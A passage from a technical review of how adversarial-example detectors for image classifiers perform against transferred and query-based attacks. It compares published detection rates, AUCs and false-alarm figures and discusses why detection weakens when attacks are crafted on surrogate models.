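*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review by Aldahdooh and colleagues, partly fills the gap left by the missing naturally trained ResNet18. On CIFAR-10, its surrogate has the same architecture as the target except for one added dropout layer, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training. Aldahdooh and colleagues call these transfer attacks "gray box" because the attacker has the target's training data but not the target itself.

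Aldahdooh and colleagues report detection rates at a fixed threshold, counting only examples that fool the target model, so harmless examples can't explain a low rate. The table covers CIFAR-10, and its averages include only the 17 attacks used in both the white-box and the transfer tests.

| Detector | 17 attacks, white-box | 17 attacks, transferred | PGD at 8/255, white-box | PGD at 8/255, transferred |
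|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and uncertainty | 45.6% | 26.0% | 92.3% | 1.9% |
| LID | 66.2% | 30.4% | 94.4% | 2.8% |
| Image statistics | 48.0% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 51.4% |
| Feature squeezing | 41.9% | 44.5% | 8.2% | 46.4% |
| SFAD | 49.1% | 65.5% | 29.5% | 26.5% |

The density and uncertainty detector measures how close an input's activations are to those of training images, and how much the model's predictions vary when random units are switched off. The image-statistics detector examines only the pixels. SFAD trains extra classifiers on the target model's activations and rejects inputs that they classify with low confidence.

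LID flagged successful transferred PGD attacks barely more often than ordinary photographs, which it flagged 1.8% of the time. The attacks were made on a near-copy of the target model, and even that small difference was enough to remove the signal LID had learned to detect.

LID's losses depend on the attack, much as they did in the tests by Gao and colleagues. The review's LID detectors were each trained on a single attack. The detection rate fell only from 53.0% to 49.4% for FGSM at 8/255 and rose from 63.6% to 88.4% for DeepFool, but it collapsed for PGD and BIM. In both independent evaluations, which used different networks and measures, LID detectors trained on PGD failed on transferred examples, while those trained on FGSM largely kept their performance.

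Detection also drops more on harder images. Averaged over the attacks used in both tests, LID's detection rate fell from 75.6% to 68.8% on handwritten digits, from 57.0% to 46.3% on house numbers, and from 49.9% to 13.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. The larger drop on Tiny-ImageNet may be partly because the surrogate used there had an entirely different architecture from the target.

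Feature squeezing, by contrast, missed most of the white-box PGD examples on CIFAR-10, but its detection rate rose more than fivefold when the PGD examples were made on the surrogate. Its average detection rate over all 17 attacks hardly changed. It has no weights fitted to white-box examples, so changing the model was less likely to hurt its detection, but a detection rate below 50% is still a weak defence.

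*HAWKEYE*, a detector by Koo, Roth and Bagchi, resembles feature squeezing with fewer brightness levels. However, it passes the whole list of output differences to a small neural network trained on FGSM examples of varying strength. Koo and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with a surrogate that differed from the target only in its starting weights. At a budget of 8/255, it detected 98.7% of white-box examples and 96.1% of transferred ones.

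From this they concluded that detection, unlike defences that hide the model's gradients, is robust against black-box attacks. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they tested only HAWKEYE and feature squeezing, which both rely on a simplified copy of the image. The review's results for LID show that other detectors can fail even when the surrogate is nearly identical to the target. HAWKEYE's training on FGSM may also have helped, since FGSM-trained detectors held up well elsewhere.

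HAWKEYE's high detection rate came with a high false-positive rate. It flagged 18.2% of normal ImageNet images in the white-box test and 21.2% in the transfer test. The attack cannot affect how a fixed detector treats normal images, so something else in the set-up must have changed between the two tests. The 2.6-point drop in the detection rate may therefore not be due to the surrogate alone.

### Query attacks and attackers who know of the detector

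Gao and colleagues also tried two published black-box attacks on CIFAR-10. TAIG is a transfer attack. CGAttack uses surrogate models to learn which perturbations tend to work, then adapts them by querying the target. For each method, they used only the best detector from the earlier tests.

| Detector | AUC on CGAttack | AUC on TAIG |
|---|---|---|
| LID | 85.13% | 61.69% |
| Mahalanobis | 95.59% | 74.52% |
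| SID | 84.44% | 90.46% |

Mahalanobis detected CGAttack better than any of the detector's six versions had detected white-box examples, but it was mediocre on TAIG. SID did better than Mahalanobis on TAIG but was the worst of the three detectors on CGAttack. Existing detectors can work well against a black-box attack, but an operator who knows only that attackers lack the target's weights can't tell which detector to install. Scores on CGAttack may be high because its queries fit the final image to the target itself, much as a white-box attack would.

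The review's tests of query attacks fit this idea, though they don't prove it. On CIFAR-10, LID caught 88.8% of the examples made by query attacks, against 30.4% of the transferred ones. But Aldahdooh and colleagues appear to have trained a new LID detector on each query attack before testing it on the same attack, which gave it an advantage it lacked in the transfer tests. They use "black box" mainly for query attacks, so a reader who takes their "black box" figures as results for transfer attacks will overestimate how well LID detects transferred examples.

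Even with this advantage, detection was uneven. On Tiny-ImageNet, LID flagged nothing in two of the four tests, one using HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, and the other using an attack that alters only a few pixels. Feature squeezing, which needs no such training, caught 84.2% of HopSkipJump examples on CIFAR-10 but only 17.8% of those from Square Attack, which uses the model's scores.

All these attackers ignore the detector. Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, studied one who knows how the detector works but has to practise on a surrogate. Their detector measures density in the last hidden layer. If z is the input's list of activations there and zᵢ are those of the N training images in the predicted class, the score is

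KD(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ exp(−‖zᵢ − z‖² / σ²)

where σ sets how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. A low density is suspicious. Pang and colleagues also changed the training of the classifier so that it spreads the leftover probability evenly over the wrong classes, which packs normal images more tightly in that layer and leaves an attacker less room to hide.

The attacker used a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that optimizes for both a wrong answer and a high density. In the white-box test on CIFAR-10, the attack hid its examples almost perfectly. None of the examples made on an ordinarily trained network had a lower density than the median training image, and only 12% of those made on a network with the new training did.

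The same attack did much worse when the attacker computed it on a 32-layer ResNet and submitted the results to a 56-layer one. The AUC was 75.0% when both networks had ordinary training and 84.9% when both had the new training. It rose to 89.1% and 90.8% when their training differed. So a greater difference between surrogate and target helped the defender here, but generally hurt the defender in Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

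The two results are compatible because the attackers were attempting different things. An attacker who ignores the detector leaves white-box traces unintentionally, and those traces may disappear when the example is used on another model. If the attacker instead uses a surrogate to craft examples that evade the detector, the evasion may not work on the target. The attack by Pang and colleagues also transferred badly. Fewer than 15% of its CIFAR-10 examples made the target misclassify, so their AUCs come from an attack that mostly failed even without a detector.

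### More recent tests

Several papers from 2026 test new detectors on transferred examples. *AEGIS* tests a detector trained with a ResNet-18 on FGSM and PGD examples made on a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121. The AUC ranged from 88.2% to 91.2%, and for both surrogates it was about two points lower on PGD than on FGSM. These are good scores, but measuring any drop requires the same detector's AUC on white-box examples from the same dataset. The AUCs of LID or SID on CIFAR-10 can't be used instead.

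*NeuroTrace* (2026) describes a stricter test of a detector that examines a graph of the target's internal computations. It trains the detector only on white-box attacks and tests it on black-box ones, then does the reverse. The reversal can separate two explanations for a poor result. Black-box examples may carry little signal of any kind, or they may carry a different signal that a detector could learn by training on them. *USAD* (2026) reports strong results on examples from surrogates as different from a ResNet-18 as a Swin Transformer. *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (2022) reports high AUCs on CIFAR-100 across architectures for a detector that does not use the target model.

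*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) proposes a way to keep using a detector after the operator replaces the target model. Different networks generally represent the same image with incompatible activations, so the method corrects the new model's activations until the old detector can use them. This requires labelled examples from the new model. A defender facing transfer attacks can't make the corresponding correction for the surrogate, because the attacker doesn't reveal which model it is.

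## Are the missed examples harmful ones?

A perturbation computed on one model often fails to fool another. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, gives success rates for many attacks computed on a ResNet-50. One of them, the skip gradient method, fooled the ResNet-50 with every altered image, but it fooled a VGG-16 73.2% of the time, a Swin Transformer 41.9% and a plain vision transformer only 18.9%. A detector protecting the vision transformer that missed all of these images would have a detection rate of zero, but about four in five of its misses would do no damage.

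Other attacks transfer much better. The one with the highest average in the same comparison fine-tunes the surrogate first, and fooled the vision transformer 75.3% of the time. So a low detection rate may overstate the danger a lot or only a little, depending on how many of the attacks work.

### Counting the harm

Suppose that a share s of the attacks fools the target model, and that the detector flags a share d of those. Undetected harmful examples then make up this share of all attacks:

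H = s · (1 − d)

The usual detection rate also counts the attacks that failed. If the detector flags a share g of the failures, its detection rate is

D = s · d + (1 − s) · g

If an attack fools the target 5% of the time and the detector never flags it, D is zero and H is 5%. If another attack succeeds 90% of the time and the detector flags half of its images, whether or not they fool the target, D rises to 50%, but H is 45%, nine times as high as for the first attack. When every attack succeeds, H equals 1 − D. Strong white-box attacks almost always succeed, so researchers who tested only those attacks had little reason to report H separately.

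### LID and the confidence of the attack

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) published the numbers needed to calculate H for LID in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They took 1,000 images that the target model classified correctly and attacked them on a different network. They then counted the attacked images that LID flagged and those that LID missed but the target still classified correctly. The remaining images are the harmful ones that LID missed.

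They also varied a setting of the attack called its confidence, κ. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small change to the image that also lowers the quantity

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

Here Z(x′) are the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and t is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The quantity falls as t's logit rises relative to the highest other logit, and stops falling once t leads by κ. At κ = 0 the attack can stop as soon as the image crosses the decision boundary. At κ = 20 the surrogate must assign the wrong class a probability at least e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times that of any other class. Lu and colleagues accepted any wrong class, but the margin works the same way.

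An image that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary may still lie on the correct side of the target's, because the two boundaries can differ. A wider margin makes the image more likely to cross both. Carlini and Wagner tested this on two handwritten-digit classifiers, each trained on half of the data. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily as the required margin, κ, increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

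The table shows Lu and colleagues' results for the Carlini-Wagner attack, as shares of all attacked images. The last two columns are calculated from their figures by subtraction.

| Dataset and confidence | Flagged | Not flagged, classified correctly | Not flagged, misclassified (H) | Misclassified if there were no detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, κ = 0 | 1.01% | 95.28% | 3.71% | 3.70% |
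| CIFAR-10, κ = 20 | 16.05% | 79.49% | 4.46% | 9.05% |
| CIFAR-10, κ = 40 | 17.70% | 72.73% | 9.57% | 15.55% |
| Handwritten digits, κ = 0 | 25.90% | 73.48% | 0.62% | 1.11% |
| Handwritten digits, κ = 20 | 34.67% | 36.79% | 28.54% | 42.04% |
| Handwritten digits, κ = 40 | 36.29% | 2.31% | 61.40% | 94.76% |

On CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, LID flagged 1.01% of the transferred examples, compared with 89.17% of white-box examples from the same attack. To within rounding, the target correctly classified every transferred image that LID flagged, so the detector prevented no errors. But there were few errors to prevent, because only 3.7% of the transferred images fooled the target.

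On handwritten digits at κ = 40, the detection rate was 36 times as high, yet 61.40% of the attacks got past the detector and fooled the model. Across all confidence levels on digits, the detection rate stayed between 26% and 39% while H rose about a hundredfold. Someone who saw only the detection rates would conclude the defence worked about equally well at every confidence level.

Even when a detector misses a larger share of transferred examples, white-box attacks can be more likely to be both undetected and harmful. Lu and colleagues don't give the success rate of their white-box attacks, but Carlini and Wagner's own tests had 100% success. If the same holds here, 10.83% of the white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at κ = 0 were undetected and harmful, about three times the share for transferred ones. On digits at κ = 40, the transferred attacks were more dangerous, with 61.40% undetected and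 harmful, compared with about 51% of the white-box ones.

The CIFAR-10 figures are low more because the attack was weak than because the defence was good. Even at κ = 40, only 15.55% of the transferred examples would have fooled the target with no detector in place. Lu and colleagues also tried the elastic-net attack, a relative of Carlini-Wagner that also penalises the sum of absolute pixel changes. One version at κ = 40 raised LID's detection rate on CIFAR-10 to 23.43%, but also doubled H to 19.38% because more of its images fooled the target.

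These tests gave LID an advantage because each detector had trained on the same attack at the same confidence as the test, which an operator couldn't arrange in practice. An operator might instead train on a mixture of confidence levels. In white-box tests on CIFAR-10, this halved the detection rate at κ = 0, from 89.17% to 44.58%, but made almost no difference from κ = 20 upwards. Lu and colleagues did not report the false alarm rates for any of these results, so it is unknown how often the detectors would flag honest users' inputs.

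### Failed attacks and the AUC

Gao and colleagues say that the target model classifies all of their normal and noisy images correctly, but they don't describe filtering the adversarial images to keep only those that fool it. In their published procedure, they attack each batch of images and keep the results, and they give no success rates for the transferred attacks. They seem to have counted failed adversarial examples along with successful ones, though the paper is unclear on this.

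If so, each of their AUCs is a weighted average:

AUC = s · AUC(successful examples) + (1 − s) · AUC(failed examples)

Suppose 30% of the transferred examples fool the target. A detector with an AUC of 90% on those examples and 55% on the rest scores 65.5% overall. A detector with 48% on the examples that fool the target and 73% on the rest also scores 65.5%. A published AUC of 65.5% could therefore come from a detector that is good at catching harmful examples or from one that is no better than guessing on them.

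Whether failed examples raise or lower the average detection rate depends on how detectable they are, and the evidence is mixed. Xu and colleagues tested feature squeezing separately on successful and failed examples from white-box attacks. It caught 84.5% of successful examples on CIFAR-10 but 22.2% of failed ones, and the gap was similar on handwritten digits and ImageNet. Few of their attacks failed, so the rates for failures are rough. But a lower rate for failures makes sense, because simplifying the image is less likely to change the model's answer if the attack hasn't changed it.

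*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) has a similar result for a detector that tracks how activations move from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10, it caught over 95% of the AutoAttack examples that fooled the target. On a balanced set of normal images and all AutoAttack examples, including those that didn't fool the target, its accuracy was 88.88%. It flagged fewer than 5% of normal images, so it must have caught only about 78% to 83% of all the AutoAttack examples.

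LID was less consistent. In the transfer tests at κ = 40, it flagged 38% of the successful Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 and 14% of the failed ones. On handwritten digits it flagged 35% of the successful examples and 56% of the failed ones, although only about one attack in twenty failed there. Failed examples could therefore have raised or lowered the AUCs that Gao and colleagues report for transferred examples, and by a different amount for each surrogate.

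Examples that fail to fool the target can't explain the whole drop in detection. The review by Aldahdooh and colleagues counted only examples that did fool the target, and LID's detection rate for PGD examples still fell sharply when they came from a surrogate model.

Xu and colleagues point out that flagging a failed attack can warn an operator while the attacker is still searching and help identify the client responsible. They leave failed attacks out of their AUC because it isn't clear what the right output for them is. An operator who wants early warning has reason to look at D, but needs H to know how many wrong answers get through.

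### Alarms when attacks are rare

Even an AUC computed only on successful examples doesn't measure how useful the alarms will be to an operator. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a million inputs contain 100 attacks and 999,900 normal images. A detector that catches 90% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 5% would raise 90 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 500 would be genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

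AUC is a poor measure of performance at such low false alarm rates. One detector could give 5% of normal images higher scores than any attack, and the other 95% lower scores than any attack. Its AUC would be 95%, but it would catch nothing at any false alarm rate below 5%. Another detector with the same AUC could give 90% of attacks higher scores than any normal image and be unable to distinguish the other 10% from normal images. It would catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms.

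Precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, is also a poor guide if the test set contains too many attacks. With equal numbers of attacks and normal images, the detector in the million-input example would have a precision of 95%. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses an evenly split test set to evaluate a detector of attacks on models that process both images and text. The detector's target false alarm rate is 2%. At one attack per 10,000 inputs, that rate would produce almost 20,000 false alarms per million inputs, compared with at most 100 true ones.

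### Setting the threshold

Recent work mostly sets thresholds on normal inputs alone, as feature squeezing does. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) explains that this is practical because attacks are few, hard to label and quick to change, while normal traffic is plentiful and fairly stable. The sparse-autoencoder detector uses only 100 normal images to set its threshold, so its 2% target depends on the two or three highest scores. Even if the threshold had been the highest of the 100 scores, the true false alarm rate would have had a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of exceeding 2%.

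Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, control that risk with a Neyman-Pearson rule. The rule sorts the scores of normal images and picks a threshold high enough that the actual false alarm rate has at most a 5% chance of exceeding its target. For a target of 0.1%, this requires at least 2,995 normal images, and they used 50,000.

The detector protects CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it with class names. Three small networks score CLIP's activations, and if their average score passes a threshold, a separate linear classifier has to confirm the alarm. Two of the networks get extra training on the highest-scoring 1% of normal images, because those images determine where a strict threshold falls. When a normal image outscores an attack, raising the threshold enough to clear the image would also let the attack through, but the linear classifier can reject the false alarm and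 still confirm the attack. Across ten repeated fits, this confirmation step removed 61.9% of the false alarms, while the average number of missed attacks rose only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066.

VoteAlign caught 99.97% of successful 40-step PGD attacks on ImageNet, with 27 false alarms per 100,000 normal images. The best competing detector caught 95.56%, with 89 false alarms. At the same 0.1% false-alarm target, feature squeezing caught 21.46% and a detector based on LID caught 22.31%. If VoteAlign's rates held for the million inputs above, and all 100 attacks fooled the model, it would catch nearly all of them and raise about 270 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in four would be genuine.

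However, a threshold set on one kind of normal image can fail badly on another. With its threshold set on ImageNet photographs for a target of 0.5% false alarms, the LID-based detector flagged 56.95% of the normal images in EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures. Resetting the threshold on EuroSAT images cut false alarms to 0.2%, but detection fell from 84.16% to 28.71%. VoteAlign raised no false alarms on the 2,000 normal EuroSAT images with either threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for prompts that try to bypass a chat model's safeguards, checks for the same problem by comparing thresholds set on curated prompts with thresholds set on real users' prompts.

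Wan and Yang ran all their attacks directly on CLIP, and none tried to evade the detector. They use "transfers" to mean that detection carries over to other attack methods and datasets, not to examples made on a surrogate. Their low false alarm rate doesn't depend on the attacker, so it should hold for a service facing transfer attacks if the service's normal images are similar to theirs. The detection rate may not hold, because the detector, like the PGD-trained LID detectors, learned from white-box PGD examples.

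## Why does the signal weaken when the attack comes from another model?

LID, the Mahalanobis detector and SID all do better, on average, on white-box examples than on transferred ones. This is unexpected, because an attacker who has the target model's weights can do everything an attacker without them can do and more, so a defence that stops the first should also stop the second. Carlini and Wagner (2017) used this argument in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* to plan their tests of ten detectors. They reasoned that if a white-box attack on a detector failed, a black-box attack would fail too, so the black-box test was only worth running where the white-box attack had succeeded.

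### The worst case and the learned case

The argument is valid if the defence holds in the worst case. For an image x, this means that for every perturbation δ within the budget, either the model classifies x + δ correctly or the detector flags it. It then doesn't matter how the attacker found δ, because the condition covers every perturbation within the budget, whether it comes from a white-box or a black-box attack.

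Published detection rates don't establish this. They are averages over the images that one attack happens to produce. Write P(A, M) for the distribution of images that attack A produces when the attacker runs it on model M, and let D(x′) be 1 if the detector flags x′ and 0 otherwise. Then

white-box detection rate = average of D(x′) over P(A, target)

transfer detection rate = average of D(x′) over P(A, surrogate)

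A high detection rate on white-box attacks does not imply a high rate on transferred ones. Suppose 1,000 different perturbations within the budget would make the target mislabel a certain picture, and PGD on the target always ends at one of the same ten. A detector that flags only those ten has a white-box detection rate of 100%. If PGD on a surrogate ends among the other 990, the detector misses the attack, even though the attacker knew less about the target.

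Carlini and Wagner's argument also concerns a white-box attacker who tries to evade the detector. In most detector papers, the detector withstands a white-box attacker who ignores it, which is a much weaker result.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector. Against a white-box attacker who knew of the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, this attacker could evade all ten with changes too small to see.

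Several failures show how narrow a detector's signal can be. One detector, attached to the target's inner layers, caught 99% of the examples from FGSM and another simple attack. On the Carlini-Wagner attack, its best trained version caught 81%, with a false alarm rate of 28%. Another detector relied on a quirk of the handwritten-digit dataset, whose images have borders that are almost always pure black. It detected the faint marks that attacks usually leave there, but had no equivalent signal on CIFAR-10. A detector based on the density of activations also worked on digits, but it relied on attacked images having a lower density than the originals, and on CIFAR-10 their density was higher 80% of the time.

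Some examples carry little of the signal that a given detector measures, whatever attacks it was trained on, so unfamiliarity with the attack explains only part of the weakening. A detector that analyses hidden-layer activations had caught 80% of the examples from an older attack with no false alarms. When Carlini and Wagner retrained it on their own attack and tested it on the same attack, its first stage caught only 62% of the examples on digits, with 37% false alarms.

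### Gradient masking

A white-box attack can also fail when harmful perturbations exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. If a defence rounds the model's score to whole steps, the score is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and FGSM changes nothing. A surrogate without the rounding has a usable gradient, and an example made on it can still push the target's score over a step. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it makes a defence look stronger in white-box tests than it is.

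Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, point out that a black-box attacker is strictly weaker than a white-box one in cryptography, but not always in machine learning, because of gradient masking. They tested nine published defences against attackers who trained their own model and transferred examples from it. One defence deliberately disrupts the gradient by replacing the network's usual activation function with a discontinuous one. Against the transferred examples, it did about as well as an undefended network or slightly worse. Seven of the nine raised the share of attacked images that the system handled correctly by less than 25 percentage points.

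One of the nine, *The Odds are Odd*, is a detector that adds noise to copies of the input and checks how the logits change. Its designers tested it on white-box PGD. Against attackers who labelled their training data by querying the defended system, its average gain was 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothes. Mahmood and colleagues note that the detector depends on the assumption that a test built for one set of adversarial examples will work for others.

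A poorly chosen attack can have the same effect as a masked gradient. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied measures how much the target model's answers vary when random units are switched off. In their first attempt to evade it, the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They found that their loss function gave gradient descent little useful information. With a better loss function, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

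Gradient masking therefore explains how a defence can pass a white-box test and fail a black-box one. It doesn't explain the drops in detection that Gao and colleagues measured for LID, Mahalanobis and SID. Their target model was naturally trained, and nothing in it hides the gradients. White-box attacks on such a model work, and the detectors catch many of the resulting examples, but they miss more of the examples made on other models.

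### What the detector learned from white-box examples

Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the detectors' reliance on the target model. The detectors depend on that model for their training examples, which contain information about its gradients, and they also use its activations. Gao and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis and ask for a deeper analysis.

Their detailed results allow a partial test of the part of the explanation about training. For each method, the six detectors differ only in the attack that produced their training examples. On CIFAR-100, all nine detectors trained on BIM or PGD examples lost about 9 to 20 points of AUC when the test examples came from a naturally trained surrogate. Of the nine trained on FGSM, DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner examples, six gained AUC and the other three lost less than 3 points. The CIFAR-10 results are similar but less consistent.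 The choice of training examples clearly causes much of the difference between detectors.

That still doesn't show that the target's gradients are the cause, since all six attacks use them. The attacks differ in how far they follow those gradients. FGSM takes one step, and DeepFool and the low-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack stop near the boundary. BIM and PGD commonly keep raising the target's loss until their last step, so their examples tend to end deep inside a region where the target is confident of the wrong class. A detector that learned to recognise this depth would miss an example that went that deep on the surrogate but not on the target. This would explain the pattern, but Gao and colleagues didn't measure the depth.

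Research on why examples transfer at all suggests what else the detector might have learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. In a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

and it is robust if it stays useful under the worst allowed perturbation:

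E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A feature f for which y · f(x) averages 0.5 is robust if an attacker can shift f by at most 0.2, because the average stays at 0.3 or above. If the attacker can shift f by 0.8, the average can fall to −0.3, and the feature then favours the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature equally, because both improve accuracy.

To show that useful but non-robust features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training picture until a standard network assigned it to a chosen class. They then relabelled each picture with its chosen class and trained a new network on the results. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly when the chosen classes were random, and 43.7% when every picture of a given class got the same wrong label, compared with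 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help identify the classes in real pictures.

Ilyas and colleagues repeated the training with five architectures. Those that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network, which suggests that examples transfer through features that both models use. They also cite work by Nakkiran, who built perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer, and a new network can't learn to classify from these perturbations.

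A white-box perturbation may thus exploit both features that many models share and quirks of the target model. Signs of those quirks would help a detector trained on white-box examples, but examples made on a surrogate would lack them. This could explain why LID lost nearly all its ability to detect PGD examples when they were made on a near-copy of the target. Ilyas and colleagues did not test detectors, however, so the link to detection is an inference.

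### What the target's activations register

Transferred examples may also disturb the target's activations less, or in different places. The best evidence comes from *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021). The researchers altered each of 990 photographs, within a perturbation limit of 16/255, until its last-hidden-layer activations in a ResNet50 surrogate were close to those of a different photograph, the goal. They did this for ten goal photographs, then passed the altered images to other networks and measured the cosine similarity between each image's activations and those of its goal. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

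With an ordinary surrogate, the similarity averaged only 0.33 in a VGG16 and 0.07 in a vision transformer. Yet in a separate attack, an ordinary surrogate still made the VGG16 predict the attacker's chosen class 40% of the time. Springer and colleagues conclude that an example can make another network assign the same wrong label without much changing most of that network's features, perhaps by changing a few very vulnerable ones. A detector that measures the whole layer might then register little change.

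The experiment doesn't test this directly. A low similarity to the goal photograph means the attack didn't move the activations where the attacker wanted, but they may still be unusual, and a detector responds to unusual activations. The measurements also cover one layer, while the LID and Mahalanobis detectors combine several.

Two results suggest that activations are not the main cause. SID uses only outputs, yet its average AUC on CIFAR-10 fell about as much as the Mahalanobis detector's. The statistical test in *USAD* uses only ResNet-18 features, yet it still detects examples made on very different networks. It tests sets of 50 images together, so faint shifts in each can add up. Its success shows that transferred examples cause some shift in the features of a network that wasn't used to make them, but the shift in a single image may be too small to detect. Carlini and Wagner tried an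 earlier set-based test that found no difference between normal and attacked CIFAR-10 images even with 10,000 at a time, so what a test compares probably matters more than how many images it uses.

A direct check would be to change only the network that supplies the activations. Gao and colleagues did this for their own detector but not for LID or Mahalanobis.

### Short of the boundary, or far past it

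An example made on a surrogate can end up almost anywhere relative to the target's decision boundary. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) reports distances to the decision boundaries of handwritten-digit classifiers. Images moved in the adversarial direction reached the surrogate network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64. Along the same line, the target's boundary was on average 0.32 away from the surrogate's. The attack used perturbations of length 5, so a typical example went well past both boundaries.

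Adversarial training of the target widened the gap between the boundaries to 0.63. On average, a perturbation of 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27 would still cross both boundaries, and this is well below the limit of 5. Tramèr and colleagues infer that the adversarial training they tested had hardly moved the boundary and stopped white-box attacks mainly by masking the gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many separate directions lead to a wrong answer. If the loss is roughly linear near the image, a perturbation of fixed length raises the loss in proportion to the cosine of its angle with the gradient. If fooling the model takes a cosine of at least α, the largest number of mutually perpendicular perturbations that can all fool it is 1/α², rounded down. For α = 0.2 this gives 25 directions, each about 78 degrees from the gradient. For two fully connected networks, they found an average of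 44 such directions on the surrogate, about 25 of which also fooled the target. For two convolutional networks, the type that most image classifiers use, the numbers were 15 and 2.

Harmful perturbations can point almost at right angles to the target model's gradient. White-box attacks follow that gradient closely, so they produce few such perturbations for a detector to train on.

The two models' decision boundaries need not be close, however. Tramèr and colleagues built a set of digit images in which two central pixels had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A quadratic classifier relied on these pixels, while a linear one couldn't use them. Both were easy to fool, but adversarial examples made on one didn't fool the other. A detector for the quadratic model that checked only the two pixels would miss every example made on the linear model, but these misses would be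 harmless because those examples don't fool the quadratic model.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, argue that similar boundaries can't fully explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric but transfer isn't. In their ImageNet tests, 58.7% of the examples made on a DenseNet with an iterative attack fooled a VGG network, but only 15.9% of those made on the VGG network fooled the DenseNet. This argument is weaker against Tramèr and colleagues' distances, which depend on the surrogate because they are measured along its adversarial direction. Wu and colleagues attribute part of transfer to the surrogate's loss surface. If the surface is jagged, the gradient follows local irregularities that other models don't have. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image smooths these out, and the resulting examples transferred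 better.

An attacker who wants reliable transfer also has to make larger changes. Carlini and Wagner needed changes with an average length of 2.05 to fool an undefended digit classifier directly, and 5.1 to fool a separately trained one 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, transferable examples needed changes about four times as large.

The strongest sign that position affects detection comes from the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues, in which feature squeezing caught far more of the successful PGD examples when they were transferred than when they were white-box. Smoothing can easily return an image just past the target's decision boundary to its correct class, but an image deep inside the wrong class should keep its wrong label. If transferred PGD examples land closer to the boundary than white-box ones, feature squeezing should do better on them and LID, which was trained on the deeper white-box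 examples, should do worse, as the review found. The review doesn't report how far past the boundary the images were, so this explanation fits the results but hasn't been tested separately.

### Surrogates with adversarial training

Adversarially trained surrogates may cause the larger drop in detection because the training changes which features a model uses, and therefore the perturbations an attacker computes on it.

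Springer and colleagues varied the strength of adversarial training by capping the length of each perturbation at values from 0 (natural training) to 5. Their surrogates were ResNet50s trained on ImageNet. The table gives the share of images that the target assigned to the attacker's chosen class, and the cosine similarity from the activation experiment.

| Target | Success, cap 0 | Success, cap 0.1 | Success, cap 1 | Similarity, cap 0 | Similarity, cap 0.1 | Similarity, cap 1 | Similarity, cap 5 |
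|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

A little adversarial training made the surrogate much more useful to the attacker, but heavy training made it less useful. Springer and colleagues suggest that slightly robust networks use features that overlap with those of every ordinary network, while very robust ones ignore many of the fragile features that ordinary networks depend on. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) adds that adversarial examples may transfer better when they are made on surrogates whose outputs change more smoothly with the input. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes using slightly robust surrogates as an accepted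 way to make targeted examples that transfer.

The perturbations probably look different too. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares maps of the image regions to which robust and ordinary networks are most sensitive. The regions were compact and matched meaningful parts of the picture in robust networks, but were broader and noisier in ordinary ones. Attacks transferred more strongly from robust networks to ordinary ones than the other way round.

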